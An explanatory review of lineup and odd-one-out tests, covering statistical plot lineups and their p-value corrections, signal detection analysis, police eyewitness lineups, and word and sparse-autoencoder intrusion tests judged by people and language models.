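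Response times followed a similar pattern. When the target was more extreme than every decoy, judges found it faster the more it stood out. When at least one decoy was more extreme, times varied widely and showed no clear trend. Some judges still found the target when one or two decoys were more extreme by the chosen measure, which suggests that they could see something the measure did not capture.

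One lineup shows how hard it is to choose a measure. Its plots showed groups of colored points from data with 100 variables, only two of which really separated the groups. The target stood out from all the decoys when measured by the smallest gap between groups, but not by the average distance between groups, because a single stray point can change that average a lot. The right measure also depends on the question. In one boxplot lineup, judges asked for the plot with the largest difference between two groups should choose plot 15, but if the question specifies which group should be higher, the answer is plot 6. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues expect this to matter less when the question is which plot is different, although a researcher then has to guess which features judges will use.

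### Why 12 of 72 is weaker evidence than it looks

The lineup of the 2012 US presidential election shows why researchers must consider whether judges saw the same decoys. Each chart had a red and a blue tower, one for each party. Each state was a block, with its height showing its electoral votes and its horizontal position showing the candidates' margin. To make a decoy, Majumder and colleagues drew a margin for each state from a normal distribution centered on the latest polls, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

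Twelve of the 72 judges picked the real result, compared with an average of 3.6 expected from guessing. The simple binomial formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The published value is 0.0077, about 34 times as large, because the researchers accounted for every judge seeing the same lineup.

The picks are not independent because one accidental feature can attract many judges, as with the unusually short summary. One decoy was the only chart in which the red tower was slightly taller than the blue one, and Majumder and colleagues suspected that some judges might choose it for that reason. The real chart could also attract judges through an accidental feature. In the extreme case, all 72 judges would agree on which chart looks oddest. If the null hypothesis were true, that chart would be the real one with probability 1/20, so a unanimous correct pick would be no stronger evidence than a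 correct pick by one judge.

VanderPlas and colleagues (2021) based their correction on how judges share lineups. The appendix to *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* describes three scenarios:

- Every judge sees a different lineup, with new data and new decoys. The picks are independent, so the binomial formula is correct. This is feasible with simulated data, but a researcher with one real dataset cannot do it.
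- Every judge sees the same real plot among new decoys. An odd decoy now affects only one judge, but all the judges still react to the accidental features of the real plot.
- Every judge sees exactly the same lineup. This is the easiest to arrange and creates the most dependence between picks.

For the third scenario, VanderPlas and colleagues give each plot *i* its own probability θ of being picked. The probabilities for the *m* plots add up to 1, and under the null hypothesis they come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a total at random into shares. When the distribution's parameter α is large, all plots are about equally likely to be picked, but when it is small, a few plots get most of the picks.

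Once the probabilities are fixed, each judge picks the target with the same probability, so the number of correct picks is binomial. But nobody knows how attractive the target happens to be. Its probability follows a beta distribution with parameters α and (*m* − 1)α, which has an average of 1/*m*. Averaging the binomial over this distribution gives a beta-binomial distribution. The p-value for *c* correct picks by *K* judges is

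$$P(C \ge c) = \sum_{x=c}^{K} \binom{K}{x} \frac{B\left(x+\alpha,\; K-x+(m-1)\alpha\right)}{B\left(\alpha,\; (m-1)\alpha\right)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. Under the same model, two judges choose the same plot with probability (α + 1)/(*m*α + 1). The table applies both formulas to the election lineup, with *m* = 20, *K* = 72 and *c* = 12.

| α | Chance that two judges pick the same plot | p-value for 12 of 72 |
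|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.049 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.022 |
| 4 | 6.2% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.002 |
| Independent picks | 5.0% | 0.0002 |

The published p-value is close to the one for α = 4. With that α, two judges agree only slightly more often than they would by guessing, yet the p-value is much larger than the binomial p-value. Small dependencies between judges matter because a panel of 72 contains 2,556 pairs. Adding judges reduces the effect of luck in individual guesses, but not the effect of the lineup's accidental features, which all the judges see.

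The Dirichlet distribution accommodates "different levels of visual interest" in the null plots, according to *Inference for Lineups* (Graphics Group @ ISU, 2020). Researchers have to estimate its parameter, α, for each type of plot because some types have more distracting features than others. To do this, they show people lineups made up entirely of null plots and measure how unevenly the picks are spread.

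Even the corrected p-value does little to explain why the election result differed from the polls. Majumder and colleagues also simulated 10,000 elections directly from the same polling averages, and about 5.3% were at least as extreme as the real one. With averages from a different source, the real result was not unusual. Their description suggests they drew each state's margin separately. If polls in different states tend to be wrong in the same direction, the simulated elections would vary too little, and an ordinary polling error could make the real chart stand out.

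### When people reject fewer models than formulas do

The largest comparison of lineups with conventional tests concerns residual plots, which statisticians use to check whether a model fits. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* reports 7,974 judgments of 1,152 lineups by 443 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each lineup had nineteen null plots and a target from a model with a known fault. In some targets, the model had missed a curve in the data, shaped like a U, an S, an M or three Us in a row. In others, the errors grew or shrank across the plot. The researchers varied the faults from obvious to almost invisible.

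Judges could pick several plots or none. If a judge picked four, each counted as a quarter of a pick, and picking none counted as picking all twenty equally. The researchers calculated p-values with the beta-binomial correction and estimated α from 720 judgments of 36 lineups without a faulty target. Varying this estimate by up to 50% changed few decisions.

The main comparison used lineups that eleven people had judged. The panels rejected 32% of the models with missed curves, while RESET, a conventional test for curvature, rejected 69%. They rejected 56% of the models with uneven errors, while the Breusch-Pagan test, which checks for this, rejected 76%. Of the models that the relevant test rejected, the panels also rejected 46% of those with missed curves and over two thirds of those with uneven errors. With one exception, they rejected no model that the relevant test had passed. The exception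 was a plot of 50 points with a butterfly-shaped spread, where the p-value was 0.026 for the panel and 0.056 for the conventional test.

Every target came from a faulty model, so these figures could mean that people miss many faults. The researchers argue instead that the conventional tests are too sensitive, because with enough data a test can detect faults far too small to affect any conclusion. On their logarithmic scale of effect size, RESET began to reject curved models at around 2, and the panels began to at around 3.25. The researchers looked at example plots and judged that the curve became a real problem at about 3 to 3.5.

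Cook describes a similar problem with nearly half a million flights at Seattle-Tacoma airport. A conventional test comparing the most and least efficient wind directions gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, but 31 of the other 34 directions also showed statistically significant differences. With so much data, almost any difference is significant, so the tests revealed little about the overall pattern. The researchers used lineups to find out which type of chart made that pattern easiest to see.

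RESET also shows the drawback of having to specify a fault in advance. It did badly on the triple-U shape because its recommended setting does not allow for such a complicated curve. A higher setting solves the problem, but an analyst would not normally know that the curve was there. The power of the conventional tests also varied considerably with how the model's predictions were distributed, while the panels were more consistent. But people were slightly better at noticing errors that spread out towards the right than towards the left, although the two patterns are mirror images and the conventional test treated them alike.

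The panels and the conventional tests disagreed on some models at every threshold. When the researchers made the tests stricter, the tests began to pass some models that the panels had rejected, so the panels were not simply applying a stricter version of the same rule. The disagreement was greater for uneven errors than for missed curves.

The case for the lineup depends on the assumption that a fault too small to see is usually too small to matter. The researchers did not measure how much each fault would have distorted later results, and they acknowledge that further work is needed to establish how large a departure is too large. They judged how important the faults were partly by looking at the plots, which favors a visual method. The gap also depends on panel size. According to the appendix, power rises with each person added to the panel, but by less each time, so a larger panel would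 have rejected more models.

The assumption is reasonable for many residual plots, where a fault's visible size is related to its effect on the model. It is much less safe for errors in text, such as the altered count in the accident summary.

### Computer vision as a judge

Panels are slow and cost money, so some of the same researchers have tried to automate them. In *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2024) trained a computer vision model to estimate from a residual plot how far the residuals are from those of a correctly specified model. The estimate is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In simulations, the computer vision model was less sensitive than conventional tests but more sensitive than human panels.

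*Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi* (2026) describes software that applies this approach. The program scores the real plot and many null plots, then checks whether the real plot's score exceeds a threshold set at the 5% significance level. It can score as many null plots as it needs, so an unlucky set of nineteen decoys is no longer a problem. The program also scores plots made by resampling the real data. If these scores overlap heavily with those of the null plots, the real plot looks much like the null ones.

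The software still lets users judge the plots themselves, either in a full lineup or with the real plot beside a single null plot. The side-by-side view is useful for a quick check, but it is not a blind test because the real plot is always on the left.

The computer vision model is less general than a human judge. It works on residual plots from one family of models and estimates a distance that its designers chose, whereas a person can react to a feature that nobody had thought of measuring. It can replace a panel when the aim is to test a regression model. But Li and colleagues trained it to estimate this distance, not to imitate human picks, so its score does not measure whether a person would have noticed the fault.

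## Lineups in which nothing is odd

In nearly all the experiments described so far, every lineup contained a target and every judge had to pick something, so the results do not show how readily a judge would raise an alarm. Measuring that requires both letting judges answer "none" and including target-absent lineups, which contain only normal items. Without target-absent lineups, "none" is always a mistake and the experimenter cannot count false alarms.

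### An experiment with a fifth answer

Reda and Szafir (2020) used both in *Rainbows Revisited*. They studied color maps, the rules for turning numbers, such as temperatures, into colors on a chart. Experts have long warned against rainbow color maps because a sharp change of hue, say from green to yellow, can look like a boundary that isn't in the data. If so, rainbow maps might also make people mistake chance differences between charts for real ones.

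Reda and Szafir's first experiment could not test this because it was a standard lineup in which 180 people had to pick the odd chart out of four. They chose correctly 69% of the time with rainbow maps and 63% of the time with maps in shades of a single color.

In the second experiment, half the lineups had three charts from one statistical model and a fourth from another. In the other half, all four charts were random samples from the same model. Participants could click on a chart or choose a fifth answer, "no discernible difference between the images". They practiced with feedback, and the researchers told them that half the lineups had no odd chart. Each person then judged 96 lineups, 24 with each of four color maps. Participants picked a chart in 68.8% of the lineups that had an odd one and in 20.3% of those without one.

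*Old Wine in a New Bottle?* (Long and Kay, 2024) reanalyzes these results. The reanalysis covers 59 participants, who made 5,664 judgments, while Reda and Szafir report 60 participants. Long and Kay argue that a well-designed lineup is a signal detection task, a kind of experiment psychologists have used since the 1950s, and that researchers should analyze it as one.

### Separating ability from readiness

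Signal detection theory assumes that each lineup gives the judge some amount of evidence that something is odd. The amount varies even when nothing is odd, because random samples sometimes look different from one another. In the usual version, the evidence from target-absent lineups follows a bell curve, and the evidence from lineups with a target follows a bell curve of the same width with a higher average. The judge sets a criterion and raises an alarm whenever the evidence exceeds it. Because the curves overlap, lowering the criterion catches more targets but also causes more false alarms.

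Two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the judge's threshold measured from the midpoint between the curves:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

The hit rate means the detection rate. The function *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of lineup apart. A judge with a positive c is reluctant to raise an alarm, and one with a negative c raises alarms readily.

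Long and Kay work through the answers of participant 300, who picked a chart in 36 of the 48 lineups with an odd one and in 15 of the 48 without. The hit rate is 0.75 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3125, which gives *z* values of about 0.67 and −0.49, so d′ is about 1.16 and c is about −0.09. This participant could distinguish the two kinds of lineup moderately well and had almost no bias between picking a chart and reporting no difference. The table splits the same answers by color map.

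| Color map | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blues (one hue) | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Cool-warm (blue to red) | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1.18 | −0.38 |
| Viridis (dark blue to yellow) | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Rainbow | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1.64 | −0.15 |

These estimates are rough. The whole difference in d′ between blues and viridis comes from a single false alarm. Long and Kay therefore also fitted one model to everyone's answers, which pulls each person's estimates toward the group average and shows how uncertain those estimates are.

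By the model's estimates, participants 310 and 313 had similar sensitivity with three of the four color maps but very different criteria. Participant 310 tended to report no difference, while participant 313 tended to pick a chart, although both knew that half the lineups had no odd chart.

Suppose two judges both have a d′ of 1.5, but one has a c of 0.5 and the other a c of −0.5. The cautious judge catches 59.9% of targets and raises a false alarm in 10.6% of target-absent lineups. The eager judge catches 89.4%, with false alarms in 40.1%. Anyone who looked only at the hit rates would think the eager judge was better at telling targets from decoys. If both had to pick an item from every lineup, they would probably score about the same, and the results would no longer show their difference in readiness to raise an alarm. Langer and colleagues draw the same distinction for people who oversee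 AI systems.

### What the reanalysis found

For an average participant, sensitivity was highest with the rainbow map and lowest with blues. It generally rose as the two statistical models became more different. The average participant leaned toward reporting no difference with every map except cool-warm, where the criterion was close to neutral.

The cool-warm result shows why the target-absent lineups were necessary. Reda and Szafir had found that rainbow and cool-warm maps produced more hits than viridis or blues. But cool-warm also produced significantly more false alarms than viridis, so some of its extra hits probably came from people being more willing to pick a chart. Rainbow produced more hits without a detectable rise in false alarms. Long and Kay therefore agree with Reda and Szafir that rainbow maps did not lead to more false discoveries, contrary to the usual warning. This finding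 applies to comparing four similar charts, and Reda and Szafir acknowledge that people might still see false boundaries when they study a single image.

Pooling all participants' answers gives a d′ of about 1.32 and a c of about 0.17. Long and Kay note that such pooling tends to understate sensitivity. The participants' caution lowered their accuracy only slightly, since a neutral criterion with the same d′ would have raised it from 74.2% to about 74.5%. Near the neutral point, moving the criterion mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other. That can still matter to a reviewer, because a missed error and an unnecessary check rarely have equally serious consequences.

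Both analyses count any pick from a lineup with an odd chart as a hit, even if the participant picked the wrong chart. Suppose that whenever participant 300 failed to notice the odd chart, they picked a chart at random as often as they picked one in the target-absent lineups, 31% of the time. About four of their 36 hits would then be picks of the wrong chart. Guessing adds equally to hits and false alarms, so this scoring does not make a pure guesser look sensitive. But the resulting d′ measures whether people can tell that a lineup contains something odd, which is easier than finding it. A reviewer might sense that one of ten summaries is wrong but remove a sound one, leaving the error in place.

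The criterion also depends on the conditions of the experiment. Reda and Szafir told participants about the even split because people who thought odd charts were rare might have reported fewer of them. A reviewer who expects almost every output to be fine may use a very different criterion than they would in a lineup experiment.

Long and Kay want future lineup experiments to copy Reda and Szafir's design and to add payoffs that give judges a reason to set a sensible criterion. They also want researchers to collect confidence ratings. Reda and Szafir did not record these, so Long and Kay could not check whether the two bell curves have the same width. Judges in forced-choice lineups may also favor certain positions, and ignoring this bias does not remove it. A full model of such preferences in a twenty-plot lineup would need nineteen extra parameters, probably too many for the available data.

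### Witnesses who expect to find the culprit

Psychologists who study police lineups met the same problem decades earlier. In a police lineup, the suspect is the target and the decoys are fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent, the culprit is missing and the lineup is target-absent, much like a plot lineup in which the null hypothesis is true. As *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* explains, picking a filler is relatively harmless because the police know at once that it is a mistake. But picking an innocent suspect can send that person to prison.

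Malpass and Devine tested the effect of a forced pick in an experiment published in 1981. A man damaged some equipment in front of 100 students and fled, and the students later viewed a live lineup of five men. Some students received a form that implied the culprit was there and listed only the numbers one to five, so anyone who wanted to reject the lineup had to ask how. The other students' form said he might be absent and included a zero they could circle to reject the lineup. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* reconstructs the counts. When the culprit was absent, 17 of 22 students picked someone on the form without a zero, compared with 9 of 27 on the form with one. When he was present, 21 of 28 identified him on the form without a zero and 19 of 23 on the form with one.

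With the option to reject, people made far fewer false picks with no visible loss of correct ones, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate loss. The form and the instructions changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

People often pick someone from a lineup even when they are allowed to pick nobody. Lampinen and colleagues showed 995 students a video of a theft and then a lineup of six photographs. By the paper's reconstruction, about 91% of those who saw a lineup without the culprit picked someone when the instructions only asked them to identify her. About 70% still picked someone when warned that the culprit might not be there. Reda and Szafir's participants had a false-alarm rate of only 20%, but they knew how often to expect an odd chart, had practiced with feedback, and did not have to rely on memory.

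*On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* (2024) reports that witnesses guess even less often when stronger instructions suggest the culprit is unlikely to be present, with no measurable change in their ability to detect the culprit.

### Choosing the fillers

Fillers present the same difficulty as decoys in a plot lineup, because a suspect who stands out attracts picks from witnesses who remember very little. Colloff and colleagues demonstrated this with 8,925 people, who watched videos of culprits with a distinctive mark such as a scar or a facial tattoo. In the fair lineups, the researchers covered the mark or added it to every face, while in the unfair ones only the suspect had it.

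The counts in *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* show that about 29% of witnesses identified the culprit in fair lineups and 57% in unfair ones. But the share who picked an innocent suspect also rose, from about 9% to 36%. (The fair lineups had no designated innocent suspect, so the 9% is the total rate of false picks divided by the six faces.) If Colloff and colleagues had used only lineups that contained the culprit, the unfair procedure would have looked much better than the fair one.

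Psychologists disagree about how to choose fillers. The usual advice is to pick people who match the witness's description of the culprit. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (2023) points out that witnesses often leave out important details, and that matching fillers to a poor description can put an innocent suspect at risk of being identified. Matching fillers to the suspect's appearance instead may make the faces so alike that even a witness with a good memory has trouble telling them apart, as *Lineup fairness* (2019) notes.

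### One face at a time

In 1985, Lindsay and Wells proposed showing witnesses the faces one at a time. They thought that witnesses who see all the faces together tend to choose whichever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit is absent. In a sequential lineup, the witness has to compare each face with memory and answer yes or no. Asking "which is most different?" in a plot lineup encourages the kind of relative judgment that Lindsay and Wells wanted to avoid.

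Early studies found that sequential lineups greatly reduced picks of innocent suspects but only slightly reduced picks of culprits. Many police forces adopted the method. In *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification*, Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues (2025) report that 61% of responding US agencies were using sequential presentation in 2020, although only about a fifth of those contacted replied.

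Much of the early evidence relied on the diagnosticity ratio, the rate at which witnesses pick the culprit divided by the rate at which they pick an innocent suspect. This ratio rises when witnesses become more cautious, even if they are no better at recognizing anyone. The two made-up judges have equal d′, but the ratio is about 5.7 for the cautious one and 2.2 for the eager one. Rotello and Chen (2016) describe an intense debate between researchers who defend the ratio and those who want to replace it with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves.

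A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion for making a pick moves from strict to lenient. Researchers usually trace it from confidence ratings, counting only the most confident picks first and then adding less confident ones. If one procedure has a higher curve than another, witnesses using it identify more culprits at the same false-alarm rate. When researchers began to use these curves for lineups in 2012, several studies found that showing all the faces together worked better than showing them one at a time.

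Kaesler and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, object that the curves also depend on the form of the test. In a fair lineup of six, even a witness who always picks someone will choose an innocent suspect only one time in six, so the curve ends at that rate. A lineup of another size gives a different curve even when witnesses remember equally well. They therefore fitted a separate signal detection model to each procedure, using data from 22 earlier studies with 3,871 participants. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the procedures, but witnesses were more cautious when they saw the faces one at a time. Kaesler and colleagues reached the same general conclusion from a new experiment and eight recent studies.

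Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, find that witnesses distinguish guilty from innocent suspects better when they see the faces together. In a laboratory study of 6,230 people by Ayala and colleagues, d′ was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. For 348 lineups run by the Houston police, Wixted and Mickes estimate 2.93 and 2.03. Witnesses were not noticeably more cautious with sequential lineups in either case. However, the sequential lineups that Kaesler and colleagues studied ended at the first "yes", which may encourage witnesses to hold out for a better match, whereas those in Houston and the laboratory study showed every face. According to *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024), experts are now divided on which presentation is better.

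### What to do with picks of the wrong person

ROC curves have another weakness, similar to the problem with counting any pick as a hit. They combine picks of fillers with rejections of the whole lineup, as *Delays reduce culprit-presence detection but do not affect guessing-based selection* (2025) explains. If the culprit is absent, rejecting the lineup is correct and picking a filler is wrong, but the analysis counts both as correct because neither accuses the suspect. Long and Kay's scoring, by contrast, separates picks from rejections but ignores which plot the person picked.

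*A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* uses all the answers witnesses give. Its model estimates separate probabilities that a witness detects the culprit, detects that the culprit is absent, picks a suspect who stands out, or guesses. Applied to Colloff and colleagues' data, the model gives a higher probability of detecting the culprit in unfair lineups (0.32) than in fair ones (0.22). In the original ROC analysis, unfair lineups made it harder to distinguish culprits from innocent suspects. These results can both be true because the distinctive mark helped witnesses find the culprit but also drew so many of them to innocent suspects that a pick became less trustworthy.

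Confidence gives some indication of which picks to trust. In the laboratory study that Wixted and Mickes analyze, the number of highly confident picks of a suspect fell from more than 400 when witnesses had seen the culprit from a simulated 10 feet to 33 at 210 feet, but 89% of those 33 were correct. The witnesses seem to have claimed certainty less often because they realized they had seen too little. But in another study, with very poor viewing conditions, only 63% of the few highly confident picks were correct.

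How much a pick can be trusted also depends on how often the suspect is guilty. Wixted and Mickes estimate that the suspect was guilty in 35% of the Houston lineups. Nobody can check this figure directly, but when they applied the same method to laboratory data in which about 50% and 61% of the lineups contained the culprit, it gave 45% and 60%. With the detection and false-alarm rates from Colloff and colleagues' fair lineups, a pick of the suspect would be right about 76% of the time if half the suspects were guilty. If only 35% were guilty, it would be right about 63% of the time, even though the witnesses were just as good at recognizing the culprit.

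## Odd-one-out tests on words and language-model features

Police and statisticians use lineups to learn about one item, the suspect or the real plot, but researchers who study language use nearly the same test to learn about the other items. They take words or texts that supposedly belong together, add one that does not, called the intruder, and ask people to find it. The intruder is the target of the lineup, and the rest of the set are the decoys. The intruder should be obvious if the set has a clear theme, so if hardly anyone finds it, the set may have no theme that people recognize.

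### Finding the intruding word

The test began with topic models, programs that look for themes in large collections of documents. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, so a topic about entertainment might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director". Because nobody has a correct list of topics to compare the results with, researchers usually judged a topic model by how well it predicted the words in new documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues asked whether the topics also made sense to people.

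In each trial, judges saw six words in random order and chose the one that did not belong. Five were the most probable words of a topic. The sixth, the intruder, was picked at random from words that were improbable in that topic but probable in another. Its low probability in the first topic made it unlikely to fit the theme, and its high probability in the other kept judges from rejecting it just because it was a rare word. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" has no theme, so they have to guess.

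The score for a topic, which Chang and colleagues call model precision, is the share of judges who find the intruder:

$$\mathrm{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the intruder in topic $k$, $i_{k,s}$ is the word that judge $s$ picked, and $S$ is the number of judges. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise. The score is the detection rate for one lineup, and random guessing would give 1/6, or about 17%. Eight Mechanical Turk workers judged each topic, so one worker could change a topic's score by 12.5 percentage points.

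The researchers compared three kinds of topic model on articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted new documents best, but people found the intruders in its topics least often. Across the three kinds, models that predicted better tended to get lower human scores. A model with more topics can fit the documents more closely, but its finer distinctions may mean little to a reader.

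However, the correlated topic model's trials may also have been harder. Chang and colleagues point out that its intruders might come from topics closely related to the one being tested. People would then miss them even if the topic was coherent.

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, measured this effect in 330 trials with topics from philosophy of science journals. Accuracy was lower when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.145). Adjusting for this similarity did not change their ranking of six topic-modeling methods, though a similar intruder could still spoil an individual trial.

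### Low scores for sensible topics

A judge can also miss an intruder because they don't know the words. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their documents after the task required too much general knowledge in early trials. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) asked workers whether they knew the words. They used at least fifteen workers per topic because they calculated that eight were too few to compare models reliably.

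Hoyle and colleagues tested one older topic model and two newer ones. A standard automated measure, based on how often a topic's words occur near each other, rated one of the newer models clearly best, but the human scores were much closer together. Workers knew most of the words in that model's topics only about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. When the researchers dropped the answers of workers who did not know the words, the model's intrusion score rose substantially, so some of its topics had scored badly because of the workers' limited vocabulary.

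Workers can also miss the intruder when the words are familiar. One topic, from property listings, included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker". Another, from death notices, included "condolences", "mourns" and "esteemed". Both make sense as newspaper topics, yet only 23% of workers found the intruder in each, barely above chance. A worker who did not think of property listings would have had little reason to group "taxes" with "bedroom".

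Prouteau and colleagues reduced the problem of unfamiliar vocabulary by recruiting philosophy students as judges, but human detection rates still did not match the automated scores. The method with the best automated score had the lowest human detection rate (69%), and the method with the second-worst automated score had the highest (90%). Judges' unfamiliarity with the vocabulary therefore cannot be the whole reason for the mismatch.

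The same design works with whole texts. *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (Stanik, Pietz and Maalej, 2021) grouped tweets to a phone company by meaning and showed two annotators three tweets at a time, two from one group and one from another. Both annotators found the odd one out in 95% of 200 trials, whereas two people guessing independently would both be right about 11% of the time.

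The rate was very high partly because the tweets in each group were so similar. The program grouped only 23% of the tweets and set the rest aside as too hard to classify. In one of the three trials that both annotators got wrong, the only consistent difference was that the intruder had the hashtag "VeryMeRewards" and the others had "VeryMeTuesday". The difference was visible in the text, as a wrong count in a summary would be, but neither annotator noticed it.

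### Texts that activate the same latent

In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) applied the word intrusion test, previously used on topics, to the numbers that language software uses to represent words. Each word has several hundred numbers, and the researchers tested whether the words with the highest values for a given number had anything in common. In two standard systems, the words mostly did not. Judges found the intruder among five words 23% of the time in one system and 26% in the other, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

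A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents such numbers as a combination of many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call each component a latent and hope it responds to one recognizable thing, such as dates or words about cooking. After Subramanian and colleagues converted the two systems this way, the rates rose to 68% and 75%.

These figures come from majority votes of three workers, so they overstate what one worker would achieve. If each worker had a 60% chance of finding an intruder and wrong picks were evenly spread, the majority vote would be right 72% of the time.

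Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to study the internal activity of large language models. To check a latent, they usually have one language model write a short explanation of it, then test how well another model can use the explanation to predict which texts activate the latent. A poor result could mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the explanation was bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by going back to the intruder test.

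Each of their trials has five short texts. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The four come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, so a trial does not mix strong and weak examples. Highlighting marks the words or word fragments that activate the latent in those four texts, and random ones in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

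Paulo and Belrose judged the trials themselves for 56 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. So for many latents, people can see what the activating texts have in common without a written explanation. But the judges had designed the test and knew what kind of pattern to expect, so other people might do worse.

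They also gave the trials to language models. Across the 56 latents, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.85. Claude usually scored lower than the humans, which Paulo and Belrose found reassuring because it suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns people cannot see.

A correlation of 0.85 means that latents easy for people were generally easy for Claude, but not that both picked the same text in a given trial or missed the same intruders. The human scores are also rough because people judged only 10 to 20 trials per latent. Someone with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score 50% or 80% on fifteen trials.

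Agreement between people is even less certain. The two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 on 40 latents, but with only three to five trials for each. Claude's scores on these latents correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. The choice of language model matters too, since Llama 3.1 8b, a much smaller model, found only 27% of intruders and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.64. A language model may be a good substitute for people for ranking latents, but this evidence does not show that it can replace a particular reviewer.

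### Fewer correct picks than guessing would give

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a latent's meaning changes with its activation strength. In these trials, all five texts activated the latent, four at one strength and the fifth at another. If the latent only detected whether something was present, strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge would pick the fifth text about 20% of the time. If it measured the degree of something, a weak text among strong ones should be about as easy to find as a strong text among weak ones.

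Neither prediction held. The judge was Llama 3.1 70b, a larger model in the same family. It found the weakest text 51% of the time when that text was placed among four of the strongest, but it found a strong text among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is below chance.

Guessing would be right about 20% of the time, so difficulty alone does not explain Llama's 13%. Something about the decoys must have led Llama to pick them. The weak texts probably had little in common, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Paulo and Belrose found that weak activations are generally harder to interpret. A strong text clearly shows what the latent responds to, so it may share something with several of the weak texts, while one weak text looks unrelated to all the others. Llama would then pick that weak text, which might be the "most different" in the ordinary sense.

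If so, these trials would have a negative δ on the distance measure that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used for plots. Llama need not have picked any single decoy especially often. If it picked the target 13% of the time, the four decoys shared the other 87% and averaged about 22% each.

People can also pick a decoy because it looks odd. In one topic that Chang and colleagues tested, the genuine words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight workers picked "taxis", so at most one found the intruder. "Taxis" did not fit with the other words, but the topic model had produced it. In the wages lineup, too, the most eye-catching plots were probably decoys.

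A detection rate reliably below chance is therefore evidence that an updated system's outputs differ from the old version's. Suppose the updated system writes a clear, typical summary, and the nine summaries from the old version each have some peculiarity. Reviewers may pick the new summary less often than chance. The usual p-value counts only an excess of correct picks, so it would be close to 1, and the company might conclude that nobody can tell the versions apart. But if reviewers picked the new summary in only 26 of 200 independent five-item lineups, for example, the probability of so few correct picks by guessing would be under 1%. To use this evidence, the experimenter has to decide in advance to test for too few correct picks as well as too many.

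With five items and a detection rate of 13%, the correction for guessing also gives an impossible result, that about −9% of judges noticed a difference. Varied decoys can therefore make a competent reviewer look worse than someone guessing. Paulo and Belrose ran this version only with Llama, so it is unknown how strongly people would be drawn to the weak texts.

### A protein model and a 50% bar

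Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the test to Boltz-1, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their five items were short chains of amino acids taken from proteins, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted a latent as interpretable if Claude found the intruder in at least half of the trials, and 17 of the 141 latents passed.

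They chose a strict bar of 50% correct. Every latent had at least 24 trials, and the chance of guessing half of 24 correctly is about one in a thousand. With a conventional 5% significance test, 61 latents would have passed instead of 17. At the median of 42 trials, 14 correct picks would be significant, even though the judge would have missed two out of three intruders. Even the 50% bar would be a poor standard for a reviewer, who could meet it while missing half of the errors.

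Jedryszek and Crook found that their judge, Claude, could fail for reasons unrelated to the latents. They tested it on 20 control latents that each responded to one kind of amino acid, so the answers should have been easy. At first Claude scored 17%, slightly below chance. They had limited its answers to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their program often could not extract a choice from the cut-off replies. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without the controls, this failure would have looked like evidence that the latents were meaningless.

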